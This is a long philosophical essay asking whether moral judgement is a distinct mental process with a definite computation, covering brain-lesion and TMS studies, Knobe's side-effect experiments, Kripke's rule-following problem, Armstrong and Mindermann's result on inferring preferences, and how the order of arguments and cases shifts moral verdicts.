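A brain region can be active during a task without being needed for it, but studying people with damage to that region can provide evidence that it is needed. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These patients were more willing than healthy people, and than patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, to approve of acts like shoving a man off a footbridge to save five others. A second team independently found the same tendency in other patients.

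Such patients keep most of their general intelligence but have blunted emotions and less empathy. Young and Dungan describe a later study in which patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did, and even more leniently than accidents in which somebody was hurt. Most people judge the accidents more leniently. The patients could apparently work out what the agent intended, but a bad intention that caused no harm didn't trouble them.

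A brain injury that removed only moral judgement would be excellent evidence that it depends on a separate process. The patient would understand other people, feel ordinary emotions and plan sensibly, but would no longer be able to tell right from wrong. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex don't fit this description, because they lose much of their emotional response to non-moral things too and still make many normal moral judgements. Psychopaths don't fit it either, because their emotional deficits also extend beyond morality.

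The absence of such a patient isn't decisive. Brain injuries follow blood vessels and the paths of tumours, not the boundaries of mental processes. If a moral process were spread thinly over the brain, no natural injury would remove it and leave the rest of the mind intact.

Researchers can also disrupt a region briefly with magnetic pulses, a technique called transcranial magnetic stimulation. Young, Camprodon and colleagues did this in 2010 to the right temporoparietal junction, after locating it in each participant with a scan. With the region disrupted, participants relied less on what the agent had intended and more on what had happened. For instance, they were more lenient towards someone who tried and failed to harm another person.

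When the pulses made intentions count for less, participants still took the outcome into account rather than answering at random. We would expect this if information about intentions reaches moral judgement through a fairly definite link, which a separate process would need to have. But the result also fits Greene's view, on which a general mechanism for understanding minds supplies one of several considerations and another general mechanism weighs them. The experiment showed that the pulses interfered with an input to moral judgement, but not what kind of process received it.

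Researchers also disagree about what the region does. Some think it directs attention to anything unexpected, including other people's surprising behaviour. Young and Dungan reply that higher-resolution scans show two neighbouring areas, one for attention and one for theory of mind. Neuroscientists disagree about this region even though many experiments have picked it out, so it isn't surprising that they can't yet identify a moral process they haven't agreed how to describe.

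### Whether any belief can matter

Psychologists can also test whether moral judgement is separate from other thinking without studying the brain, by asking whether it is encapsulated like one of Fodor's modules. Fodor thought that perception and language were encapsulated, but that what he called central thought, in which people decide what to believe and do, was not.

Fodor's argument in *The Modularity of Mind* starts from science. Scientists testing a theory can't say in advance which facts will turn out to be relevant. A discovery in botany might bear on a question in astronomy. Scientists also prefer a theory partly for how well it fits with everything else they believe, for example because it makes the whole simpler or requires fewer changes. Fodor called the first feature isotropy and named the second after the philosopher W. V. Quine. He thought that ordinary belief had both features,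 though it was less careful than science. A system that can consult only its own store of information could have neither.

To weigh a moral argument, a person may need any of her beliefs, and sometimes a sense of how they all fit together. Facts about atmospheric chemistry made driving to work a moral question, and facts about lobsters' nerves might do the same for cooking them. Nobody writing down the rules of kindness two hundred years ago could have listed these facts as relevant. People also reject a moral principle because it clashes with other principles they hold, or because it would commit them to something absurd in a case nobody had mentioned.

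Fodor's comparison with science may exaggerate what individuals do. Scientists work in large groups for decades, whereas someone deciding whether to report a colleague may have an evening and will think of only a few of the relevant considerations. Defenders of modularity, such as Carruthers, can say that a mental process might use only a small part of what a person believes on each occasion, even if it could use any of those beliefs at some point. This is plausible, but it makes encapsulation a much weaker claim, because learning one relevant fact can still change the person's verdict later.

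How many links moral thinking has to the rest of the mind also depends on what we count as a link. A court may receive evidence only through documents that the parties submit, but those documents can be about anything. Moral thinking could similarly receive all its information through a description of the case, and so have few links to the rest of the mind while still being open to all of its beliefs. But the person has to decide what goes into the description, and on McDowell's view that is a large part of moral thinking.

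Some moral *reactions* are probably encapsulated. The people who hammered a plastic "leg" knew it was only a pipe, but their blood vessels constricted anyway. That knowledge did affect their judgement, since they didn't conclude that hammering a pipe was wrong.

Haidt and two colleagues looked for moral verdicts that persist as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. They told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no regrets. Many students called it wrong, gave reasons the story had ruled out, and kept to their verdict when the interviewer pointed this out. This could be encapsulation, but in 2015 Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people don't believe such an act would be harmless. If so, these people are drawing on what they know about families, which an encapsulated process could not do.

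### The chairman who didn't care

If moral judgement were a separate final process, it would evaluate what someone did and intended after other parts of the mind had worked that out. Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment with the company chairman is the best-known evidence that moral judgement also influences what we think someone intended.

Knobe gave the story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read the version in which the programme harms the environment, and 82% of them called the harm intentional. The other half read the version in which it helps the environment, and only 23% called the help intentional.

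A second experiment with 42 people had a similar result. In the story, a lieutenant orders his squad to the top of a hill and doesn't care that this will move some of the soldiers into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. When the side effect was harmful, 77% called it intentional, compared with 30% when it was helpful. Across both experiments, people thought the agents deserved a lot of blame for the bad effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) but little praise for the good ones (1.4).

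The chairman seems to have the same state of mind in both stories, since he knows about the side effect and is indifferent to it. Knobe concluded that whether people think an effect is good or bad influences whether they think someone brought it about intentionally. He later explained this with a comparison to drinks. At room temperature, coffee is cold and beer is warm, because we expect coffee to be hot and beer to be chilled. We likewise expect people to be against harming the environment and at least slightly in favour of helping it. By those standards, an indifferent chairman is strikingly willing to harm it and strikingly unenthusiastic about helping it.

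On this explanation, evaluation is part of how people ordinarily understand minds. Others think it only interferes with that understanding. Someone who is angry with the chairman wants to blame him, and may stretch the word "intentionally" to do so. The asymmetry would then be a performance error, and people's underlying ability to judge intentions could be independent of morality. But Young, Cushman and colleagues reported in 2006 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex gave the usual answers about the chairman. Since these patients have blunted emotions, anger probably doesn't cause the asymmetry. People might still infer intention from blame without emotion.

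The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that the effect comes from what "intentionally" implies in conversation. Saying "He didn't do it intentionally" normally excuses a person, so people avoid saying it about the chairman even if it is literally true. This would explain the answers about "intentionally". But people show a similar asymmetry when researchers ask whether the chairman *decided* to harm the environment or was *in favour* of harming it, and denying those things doesn't excuse him in the same way.

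Edouard Machery offered an explanation that doesn't involve morality. In one of his stories, Joe wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version the cashier says that it now costs a dollar more, and in the other that it comes in a free commemorative cup. Joe doesn't care either way and buys it. About 95% of participants said that he intentionally paid the extra dollar, but only 45% said that he intentionally got the cup. Machery thinks that people see the dollar as a cost that Joe accepts to get the smoothie, and harm to the environment as a cost that the chairman accepts to make a profit, whereas a benefit such as the free cup doesn't have to be accepted for the sake of something else.

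Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo proposed in 2010 that people are just making sensible inferences. Someone who does what a norm requires may be following the norm, so we learn little about him from it. We learn more about what someone wants when he breaks a norm, because he had a reason not to act and acted anyway. They found the same asymmetry with merely conventional norms. If they are right, people use their knowledge of norms as evidence about minds, and can judge what someone intended without first judging anyone morally.

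The basic finding has held up better than many in psychology. Dozens of laboratories in the Many Labs 2 project repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 participants and reported in 2018 an effect at least as large as Knobe's. But the effect isn't universal. Philippe Rochat and colleagues tested eight cultures and reported in 2017 that the asymmetry was often weaker than in the original experiment. It was reversed in rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, where people were more likely to call the *good* side effect intentional. Follow-up experiments suggested that this had to do with the chairman's high status, so how people judge intentions may depend on what they expect of someone in his position.

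Moral judgement could still be a separate process if it fed back only into judgements of intention. But Knobe and others have since found similar asymmetries elsewhere, for example in judgements about causes. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only the assistant is allowed to. Later the receptionist needs a pen and there are none left. Most people say that the professor caused the problem, even though the assistant did the same thing. If moral judgement affected enough other kinds of judgement in this way, it would no longer be nearly decomposable from the rest of the mind.

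Young and Dungan, by contrast, suggest in a footnote that if the mind systematically transforms ordinary information about causes and intentions when it makes a moral judgement, this might be evidence for a moral faculty. It would be good evidence if moral judgements alone had this effect. But the same asymmetry appears with Joe's extra dollar and with Uttich and Lombrozo's conventional norms, so it probably comes from a more general habit of comparing what people do with what we expect of them.

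## Which computation a brain is performing, and what counts as an error in it

Even if moral judgement has no machinery of its own, someone might still be able to describe what it computes, but only if it computes a definite function. When Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that "right" refers to a computation people embody, Richard Chappell asked what determines which computation that is.

In Chappell's example, Bob and Sally disagree about which wire to cut. He asked which facts about them would determine whether one had misapplied a shared rule or they were following different rules. A reader suggested that the rule is whatever computation a person's brain performs when she works out what to do. Chappell answered that the same problem arises for computations, because the physical facts about a brain seem to fit many of them. Which computation they fit depends on which details we leave out and which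 outputs we treat as mistakes.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a faulty calculator is of limited help because we judge a calculator by the question its user has in mind. Another reader pointed out that people design calculators to answer their questions, whereas natural selection "designed" humans only to make more copies of their genes. Nobody had a moral question in mind when human brains evolved, so we need another way to say when a brain has made a moral error.

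### Rocks, walls and word processors

Some philosophers have argued that the physical facts about a system hardly restrict which computation it can be said to perform. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle thought that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

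Putnam considers a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and an object such as a rock over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings constantly change it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its conditions during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If "A" means "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and "B" means "in s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. If we group the conditions differently, the same rock has followed some other sequence, such as the one a brain goes through when someone decides that a theft was wrong.

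If carrying out a computation takes no more than this, Yudkowsky's claim is empty, because Bob's brain and the rock would both embody Sally's moral standards as well as Bob's.

Chalmers replies that carrying out a program also depends on what an object would do in other circumstances. A machine that goes from A to B must do so reliably, but the rock would have ended up in some other state if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The program may also include a rule for going from C to D, even if the machine never enters C on this occasion, and Putnam's construction gives us nothing in the rock that behaves like C. Most useful programs respond to inputs as well. To say that a calculator multiplies is to claim that it would show 42 if we entered 6 times 7, even if nobody ever does.

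Chalmers found that some very simple devices still pass this test. For example, one device might always display 0, while another does a long calculation to determine whether a number is prime and then displays 0 either way. If we add to the first device a record of every number entered and a dial with enough settings, we can match its internal states to the second device's for every possible series of inputs, so the first device counts as testing for primes.

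Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring that the parts of a program's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that each part change in response to the others as the program specifies. An object that wasn't running the program could appear to meet this requirement only if each part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the object would triple in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

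This requirement rules out rocks and walls. Chalmers admits he hasn't found the exact condition that would also exclude these impossibly large fakes. He also worries that his requirement is too strict, because some computers move data between parts of memory while a program runs. A moral process spread across the brain and sharing neurons with other tasks might fail the requirement for a similar reason.

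Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a limited time, every ordinary object goes through the same series of states as a given program does on a particular run. We can accept this here, because a description of Bob's moral judgement has to cover more than one run, and should include what he would say about cases he hasn't met.

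Chalmers still expects a brain to carry out many computations, depending on which part we look at and in how much detail, and he accepts that our choice of description may depend on our purposes. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories, including Chalmers's, allow one system to carry out several complex computations at once.

A circuit with two switches and a lamp shows how this can happen. Two people each set one switch, and the lamp lights only when both switches are up. If "up" and "lit" mean yes, the circuit computes whether both people said yes. If "down" and "dark" mean yes, it computes whether at least one of them did. Both descriptions are correct for every position of the switches, including positions nobody has tried.

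Perhaps only a few ways of describing a brain would predict much about it. Physicists can describe water molecule by molecule or in terms of pressure and flow, but most other ways of summarising the molecules would predict very little. But even the best description of a brain would include its lapses. If Bob tends to miscount the people in danger when he is tired, the causal structure that Chalmers wants us to match includes that tendency. We can't tell from that structure whether the miscounting is part of Bob's rule or a failure to follow it.

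### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised this problem for addition. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks her for 68 + 57. She says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

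Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, and if she meant quus, she should now have said 5. The sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition. She might say that she learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result, but he can ask the same question about what she meant by "counting".

The obvious answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along, since she would have said it if asked. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002) lists three problems Kripke raised for this answer: error, finitude and self-knowledge. People are disposed to make mistakes, so if the woman usually forgets to carry in long sums, the function that matches her dispositions counts her wrong answers as correct. Her dispositions are also finite, whereas addition covers numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Finally, she seems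 to know what she means without predicting her own behaviour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the argument as a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. A note adds that Kripke didn't endorse the argument, but presented Wittgenstein's thinking as it had struck him. In the solution he presents, we count someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we need no further fact about her.

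Other philosophers have tried to say which of a person's dispositions determine the computation her brain is performing. They might be the ones she has when nothing interferes with her thinking, but interference then has to be defined as something other than whatever makes her get the answer wrong. Some appeal instead to what a mental capacity evolved to do. This is more promising for arithmetic than for morality, because natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and few people would accept that as the standard for their moral mistakes.

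If Kripke's argument shows that nobody follows a definite moral rule, it also shows that nobody adds. Nearly everyone is confident that people do add, so the argument alone isn't a good reason to deny that people follow definite moral rules. But the moral version is harder to dismiss, because the rival interpretations of "wrong" are often ordinary moral views, whereas nobody expects to meet a person who uses quus.

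Suppose Bob has condemned every lie he has heard of, all of them told for gain. He then hears about a woman who lied to protect her neighbour from a violent husband, and he says that she did nothing wrong. Perhaps his rule never covered lies like hers, or perhaps it did and sympathy caused him to make a mistake. His past verdicts fit both explanations. So does his disposition to excuse her, because it might be a disposition to make a mistake.

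We also have an independent way to check arithmetic. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined that nine calculators in ten gave 1,967 for 19 times 103. We could show they were wrong by laying out pebbles and counting them. The reader thought that for a moral question, we can only examine more calculators.

### Giving at +1, −1 and 0

Kripke's sceptic relies on the woman having answered only some of the possible questions. But the problem remains even if we know everything a person would do, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This result is why Stuart Armstrong decided to look for preferences inside the head.

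They imagine an observer who already knows how a person would act in every possible situation, and so can learn nothing more by watching. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns these values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and lapses.

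Suppose Nora often finds herself with £10 that she can either give away or keep, and she always gives it away. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses three kinds of explanation, which in her case look like this:

| Nora's planner | Value of giving | Value of keeping | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest value | +1 | 0 | Gives |
| Picks the action with the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Gives |
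| Gives out of habit, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Gives |

No test of Nora's behaviour can rule out the minimiser explanation, absurd as it sounds. If we find that she will skip a coffee to be able to give, the maximiser explanation is that the coffee is worth +0.5 to her and giving is worth +1. Under the minimiser explanation, the coffee is worth −0.5 and giving is worth −1, and she picks the lower number. Whatever she does, we can reverse both the values and the planner and get the same behaviour.

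The habit explanation generalises. For any behaviour and any set of values, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from those values, because a planner can ignore the values it is given. So Nora's behaviour is compatible with her having any values at all.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Suppose a helper has to give or keep £10 for her, and the true value of each option could be anything from −1 to 1. If the helper gives when giving is worth −1 and keeping is worth +1, she is 2 points worse off than if the helper had kept the money. Keeping is just as risky, because the values might be the other way round. The helper's safest policy is to toss a coin, which reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some possible set of values makes the loss at least half as bad as the worst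 possible one.

The argument applies to moral verdicts too. Even if we know every verdict Bob would give, we can explain them by a moral standard he applies perfectly, by the opposite standard applied in reverse, or by no standard at all. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Similarly, an observer can't derive what Nora values from what she does without assuming something about how she plans.

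### Simplicity and charity

Scientists often have many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Nora would do is a million lines long. We can turn it into the habit explanation by adding a few lines that set all her values to 0 and have her do whatever the program outputs. No other explanation can be much shorter than a million lines, because we could then add a few lines that run its planner on its values and get a shorter program for her behaviour. A sensible explanation, on which Nora has real values and real weaknesses, can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the habit explanation. Reversing the sensible explanation,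 so that she values the opposite of everything and always picks the worst option by those values, adds little more than two minus signs to its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation would be much longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this influence as an error has to specify its size for each good. The explanation's length also depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

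Preferring simpler explanations isn't a moral assumption, but it gives too little reason to choose one explanation of Nora over another. The explanations differ mainly in what counts as a value and what counts as an error, and changing these labels hardly affects how long an explanation is.

June Ku also wants to interpret people charitably. Charity rules out the minimiser, who does the worst thing available every time. But if charity just meant attributing as few errors as possible, an interpreter would never have to attribute any, because nothing Nora does counts as an error on either the maximiser explanation or the habit explanation. If a man locked himself out every month, such an interpreter would have to say that he wants to be locked out or doesn't care whether he is.

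A charitable interpreter therefore has to assume that people make some errors and decide which ones are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that guide this decision *normative assumptions*. They concern which values people probably have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can learn them from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share some of these assumptions.

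People differ in some of the ways they explain behaviour and judge choices. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Ten years earlier, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle involving gambles. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds.

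Some normative assumptions have little to do with morality, and few people would dispute them, such as the assumption that people don't usually aim at the opposite of what they want. Others are plainly moral. Suppose Bob says it would be right to divert a train away from his brother and towards two strangers. His moral function might give extra weight to family, or it might be impartial and he misapplied it because of a bias. An interpreter who admires family loyalty will find the first explanation more charitable, and one who thinks every life counts equally will prefer the second, so each would be using their own morality to decide what Bob's is.

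### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is about behaviour, but two people who behave alike may have very different brains. An appendix to their paper gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker and has three kings and two tens. Given the cards on the table, her opponent can beat her only if he holds both remaining tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, which means giving up, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards.

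She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this situation, the two explanations attribute opposite desires to her.

If we could read Alice's mind as a program, we might be able to tell which explanation is true. The two possible programs make the same decision, but one estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

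This only works if we know what the parts of the program represent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a variable called "chance of winning" might not represent the chance of winning, and patterns of brain activity have no labels at all. We have to work out what a pattern represents from its causes and effects. If a signal in Nora's brain rises when she gives, makes her more likely to give again, and occurs along with pleasure and with her saying that she is glad she gave, it is far more natural to call it a sign of value than a sign of harm. That judgment requires a theory of how mental states get their content, but it doesn't require any moral views.

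Evidence about the brain is therefore the best way to exclude the minimiser, and we could also use it to find out whether Nora gives out of habit. It is less useful for distinguishing Bob's standards from his biases. A neuroscientist might discover that disgust influences his verdicts on interracial marriage and sympathy his verdicts on slavery. If both influences followed the same pathway in his brain, she couldn't tell from the scans alone that the first was a distortion and the second an insight.

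### What the person would correct

We might count something as an error if Bob himself would correct it once he noticed it. One reader answered Chappell along these lines, arguing that someone who is miscalculating will calculate correctly when you show him the mistake, whereas someone with a different morality won't change his mind and will simply be your enemy.

This spares an outsider from deciding what Bob ought to value. If he is ashamed of his disgust when somebody points it out, the disgust isn't part of his standard. But people also revise their views because they are exhausted, drunk or frightened, so we have to say which corrections count. We might require him to be calm and well informed, but even calmness is controversial, because some people notice an injustice only when they are angry. Whoever sets the conditions is again making a normative assumption.

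Bob could set the conditions too, but he may have no settled view about them. His approval of the conditions afterwards isn't enough either. Recruits who have spent a year in a cult may sincerely say that they learned to see clearly there, and that everybody should go through the same training. If approval afterwards were enough, any indoctrination that taught people to value indoctrination would count as correcting their errors.

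Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. Even the order of questions can affect what people say they value, and most people have blind spots about their own biases. Chappell also worried that different arguments might correct Bob in different directions, and that there would be no fact about which result was his original morality.

Chappell also objected that, on Yudkowsky's view, no one could be stubbornly wrong. Suppose Bob holds two contradictory moral beliefs, and no argument will ever move him from either. If his errors are only what he would correct, he has made none, and the contradiction is part of his morality. Yudkowsky could answer that Bob's own standards condemn contradictions, even though Bob will never admit that they apply to him. But that reply gives some of Bob's standards authority over his other attitudes, and his refusal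 to change might equally mean that he cares less about consistency than he claims.

### Accepting several answers

If several moral functions fit Bob about equally well, we could also keep them all instead of looking for a single correct description, and treat a question as settled when they agree on it. For example, an impartial function and one that favours his family would probably both forbid him to torture his neighbour for fun.

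Another of Chappell's critics compared this kind of uncertainty to the uncertainty engineers face. Nobody has a perfect model of the physical world, but bridges still stand because an engineer's model only has to be good enough. This is only partly reassuring, because an engineer whose bridge collapses learns that something was wrong with her model. Someone with the wrong model of Bob's morality may never find out, particularly if she has classified all the evidence against it as Bob's mistakes.

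Keeping several explanations also helps only after we have excluded the strangest ones. If we think Nora is either a maximiser or a creature of habit, giving is worth +1 or 0 to her, so a helper should give on her behalf. If we put the minimiser back, giving could also be worth −1, and the explanations no longer agree on what the helper should do. We could assign probabilities to them, for example 60% to the maximiser, 30% to habit and 10% to the minimiser. Giving is then worth 0.6 − 0.1, or +0.5, on average. But all three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, so the probabilities have to come from our assumptions about what people are like.

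This approach gives a partial answer to Chappell's question about Bob and Sally. If both people's rules require cutting the blue wire under every acceptable description, then Sally has miscalculated when she says to cut the brown one. If, under every acceptable description, Bob's rule requires cutting the blue wire and Sally's requires cutting the brown one, they are following different rules. In the remaining cases, there may be no fact about whether they are disagreeing or talking past each other. Yudkowsky needs these cases to be uncommon among humans, and how common they are depends partly on which descriptions we accept.

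Which descriptions we accept will depend partly on moral views, as it did with Bob and his brother. This limits Yudkowsky's hope that our moral reasons have a description that someone without moral feelings could apply. A person with no moral sensitivity might be able to use the finished description, but they would have had great difficulty finding it, because they could not have judged which of Bob's verdicts to treat as mistakes.

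## Whether the same moral arguments always lead to the same conclusion

Even if we knew which of Bob's verdicts were mistakes and exactly how he weighs moral arguments, his answer to a moral question could still depend on which argument he heard first. His moral thinking would still have a separate description, but it would have to account for the order in which he heard the arguments. Yudkowsky needs more than a separate description, because he treats a person's present values as an approximation to those she would have after hearing every argument. If order matters, she could end up with any of several sets of values.

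### Why moral arguments aren't proofs

Wei Dai, in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), compares moral reasoning with mathematics. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, and if the system is consistent, no one will later prove the opposite. We have no such check for moral arguments, and people constantly overturn one with another. For all we know, Dai says, someone thinking about fairness is on a "random walk", moving from one conclusion to the next as arguments occur to her. She might have accepted entirely different conclusions if the arguments had come to her in a different order, or if she had been in a different mood.

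Dai doesn't claim to know that this happens. He thinks careful reasoning must at least not depend on the order of the arguments or the reasoner's mood. He asks whether Yudkowsky has shown that moral reasoning meets this standard, which Yudkowsky had not done when Dai asked.

One of Yudkowsky's readers had raised a related problem in 2008. A person's moral views might behave like a ball on a hilly landscape, which rolls into the nearest valley and stays there. She might hear every argument and settle on one set of views, although a cup of coffee at the right moment would have led her to another. Richard Chappell similarly worried that different arguments might correct Bob along different paths, each ending in a conclusion that nothing would change.

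A person's moral views might drift at random and never settle, or she might settle on a firm opinion partly by accident. Either would be a problem for Yudkowsky, but the second is harder for her to notice in herself.

### A model with two arguments

Ruth wonders whether it is permissible to read her teenage son's messages. She starts with a confidence of 0.5 that it is. She will hear one argument for (he may be in danger) and one against (he is entitled to some privacy). Each argument shifts her confidence toward its side by 0.3 if she is neutral or leans that way, and by only 0.1 if she leans the other way.

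| Order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Ruth hears the same two arguments in either order, but she ends up on opposite sides. Hearing both again widens the gap. Another round moves her from 0.7 to 0.9, or from 0.3 to 0.1, whichever argument comes first this time. At 0.9, she would have to hear the opposing argument five times in a row before she changed sides.

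The order of the arguments matters because her current opinion determines how much each one counts. If the argument in favor always multiplied her odds by four and the argument against always divided them by four, her confidence would go from 0.5 to 0.8 and back, or from 0.5 to 0.2 and back, ending at 0.5 in either order.

Sometimes one argument should affect how much another counts. If Ruth learns that her son has asked her to check his messages, the argument from privacy loses most of its force. This should be true even if she heard the privacy argument first, because she can go back and weigh it again, though in the model she never does.

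### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Psychologists have mostly varied the order of cases, not of arguments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of hypothetical cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair was Push, which resembles Frank's case on the footbridge, and Switch, which resembles Denise's. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

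The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, the researchers asked whether using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch first said yes, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates, it was 62% versus 29%. Schwitzgebel's simplest interpretation is that philosophers are skilled at finding principles to justify judgments they made for other reasons.

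The two researchers then tried to shrink the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a version with a lever and a trapdoor, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

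Switch scored an average of 3.2 (slightly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers no less if they knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

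### How much the experiments show

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that most such studies ask people to judge each case as they read it. Someone who judges the second case differently after reading the first may have learned something from the first, and the order might no longer matter once she has read both. Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn much from a trolley case, and that participants answered the question about principles after reading all the cases.

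That is a good reply to the objection, but it relies on a result that the 2015 study didn't reproduce. In that study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the principle when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, which is no reliable difference. The second study differed from the first in its accompanying cases and in asking half the participants to reflect. Still, the evidence that order changes what people think after they have seen all the cases is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their answers as they go through them.

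Another philosopher, Regina Rini, found it odd that order affected experts. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out whether we should save a drowning child, because he has been giving his answer for forty years. Rini suggested that some of the philosophers had no settled view to remember. In the 2015 study, those who said they had a settled view were no less affected by order, but Rini doubts that people can report this accurately on a questionnaire. She also notes that most participants may have been unaffected. The share who rated Push and Switch equally was 24% in one order and 45% in the other, a difference that a fifth of the participants could account for.

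Order effects can also be small or absent. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) calculate that order moved the ratings of Switch by only half a point in the 2012 study. They also warn against generalising from trolley cases to the rest of morality. An experiment in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* that put an unrelated item between the two dilemmas found no effect of order.

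Order matters outside trolley cases too. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, gave pairs of life-or-death legal cases to 1,023 people, nearly all of them laypeople. In each pair, order changed judgements of one case but barely affected judgements of the other. Since courts follow precedent, the order in which cases happen to arrive could shape the law for decades. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, varied the order of facts within a single story. Participants relied more on whichever they read last, the agent's intention or the outcome. Ruth, by contrast, gives most weight to what she hears first, so no single correction for order would suit every case.

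### Whether early mathematics was in the same state

The reader who reminded Dai of the Pythagoreans thought that bad reasoning about a subject doesn't make the subject indefinite. The Pythagoreans had no clear definition of a number, and they may well have reached different answers depending on how someone put the problem. But the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side is not a fraction of whole numbers, whatever they thought. Perhaps moral thinkers are in the same position, and nobody has yet defined their subject clearly, as Euclid later did for mathematics.

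Others in the discussion were less hopeful. One said people had been waiting since before mathematics began and still didn't agree on definitions. Another said that someone who gets arithmetic badly wrong can't pay the rent, but saw no sign that societies with better morals had prospered more. The first reader answered that numbers are among the simplest things people think about and human preferences among the most complicated, so slower progress is no surprise. Dai suggested that nobody may ever be able to reason carefully about which mathematical sets really exist, either.

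The comparison with mathematics assumes that moral questions already have answers that careless reasoners get wrong, just as the length of a diagonal was unaffected by the Pythagoreans' confusion about it. Yudkowsky can't assume this as easily as someone who thinks moral facts are independent of human minds, because he thinks people's own minds, including which arguments would sway them, determine the question they are asking. If the order of the arguments affects which ones sway them, their minds may not determine a single question.

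### Treating order effects as mistakes

Order effects may be performance errors, like forgetting to carry in addition. Few people would say that an act was wrong because they had read about a different one first, and most would want to correct for this influence if they noticed it. That is a better reason to call it an error than we have for many other influences on moral judgement.

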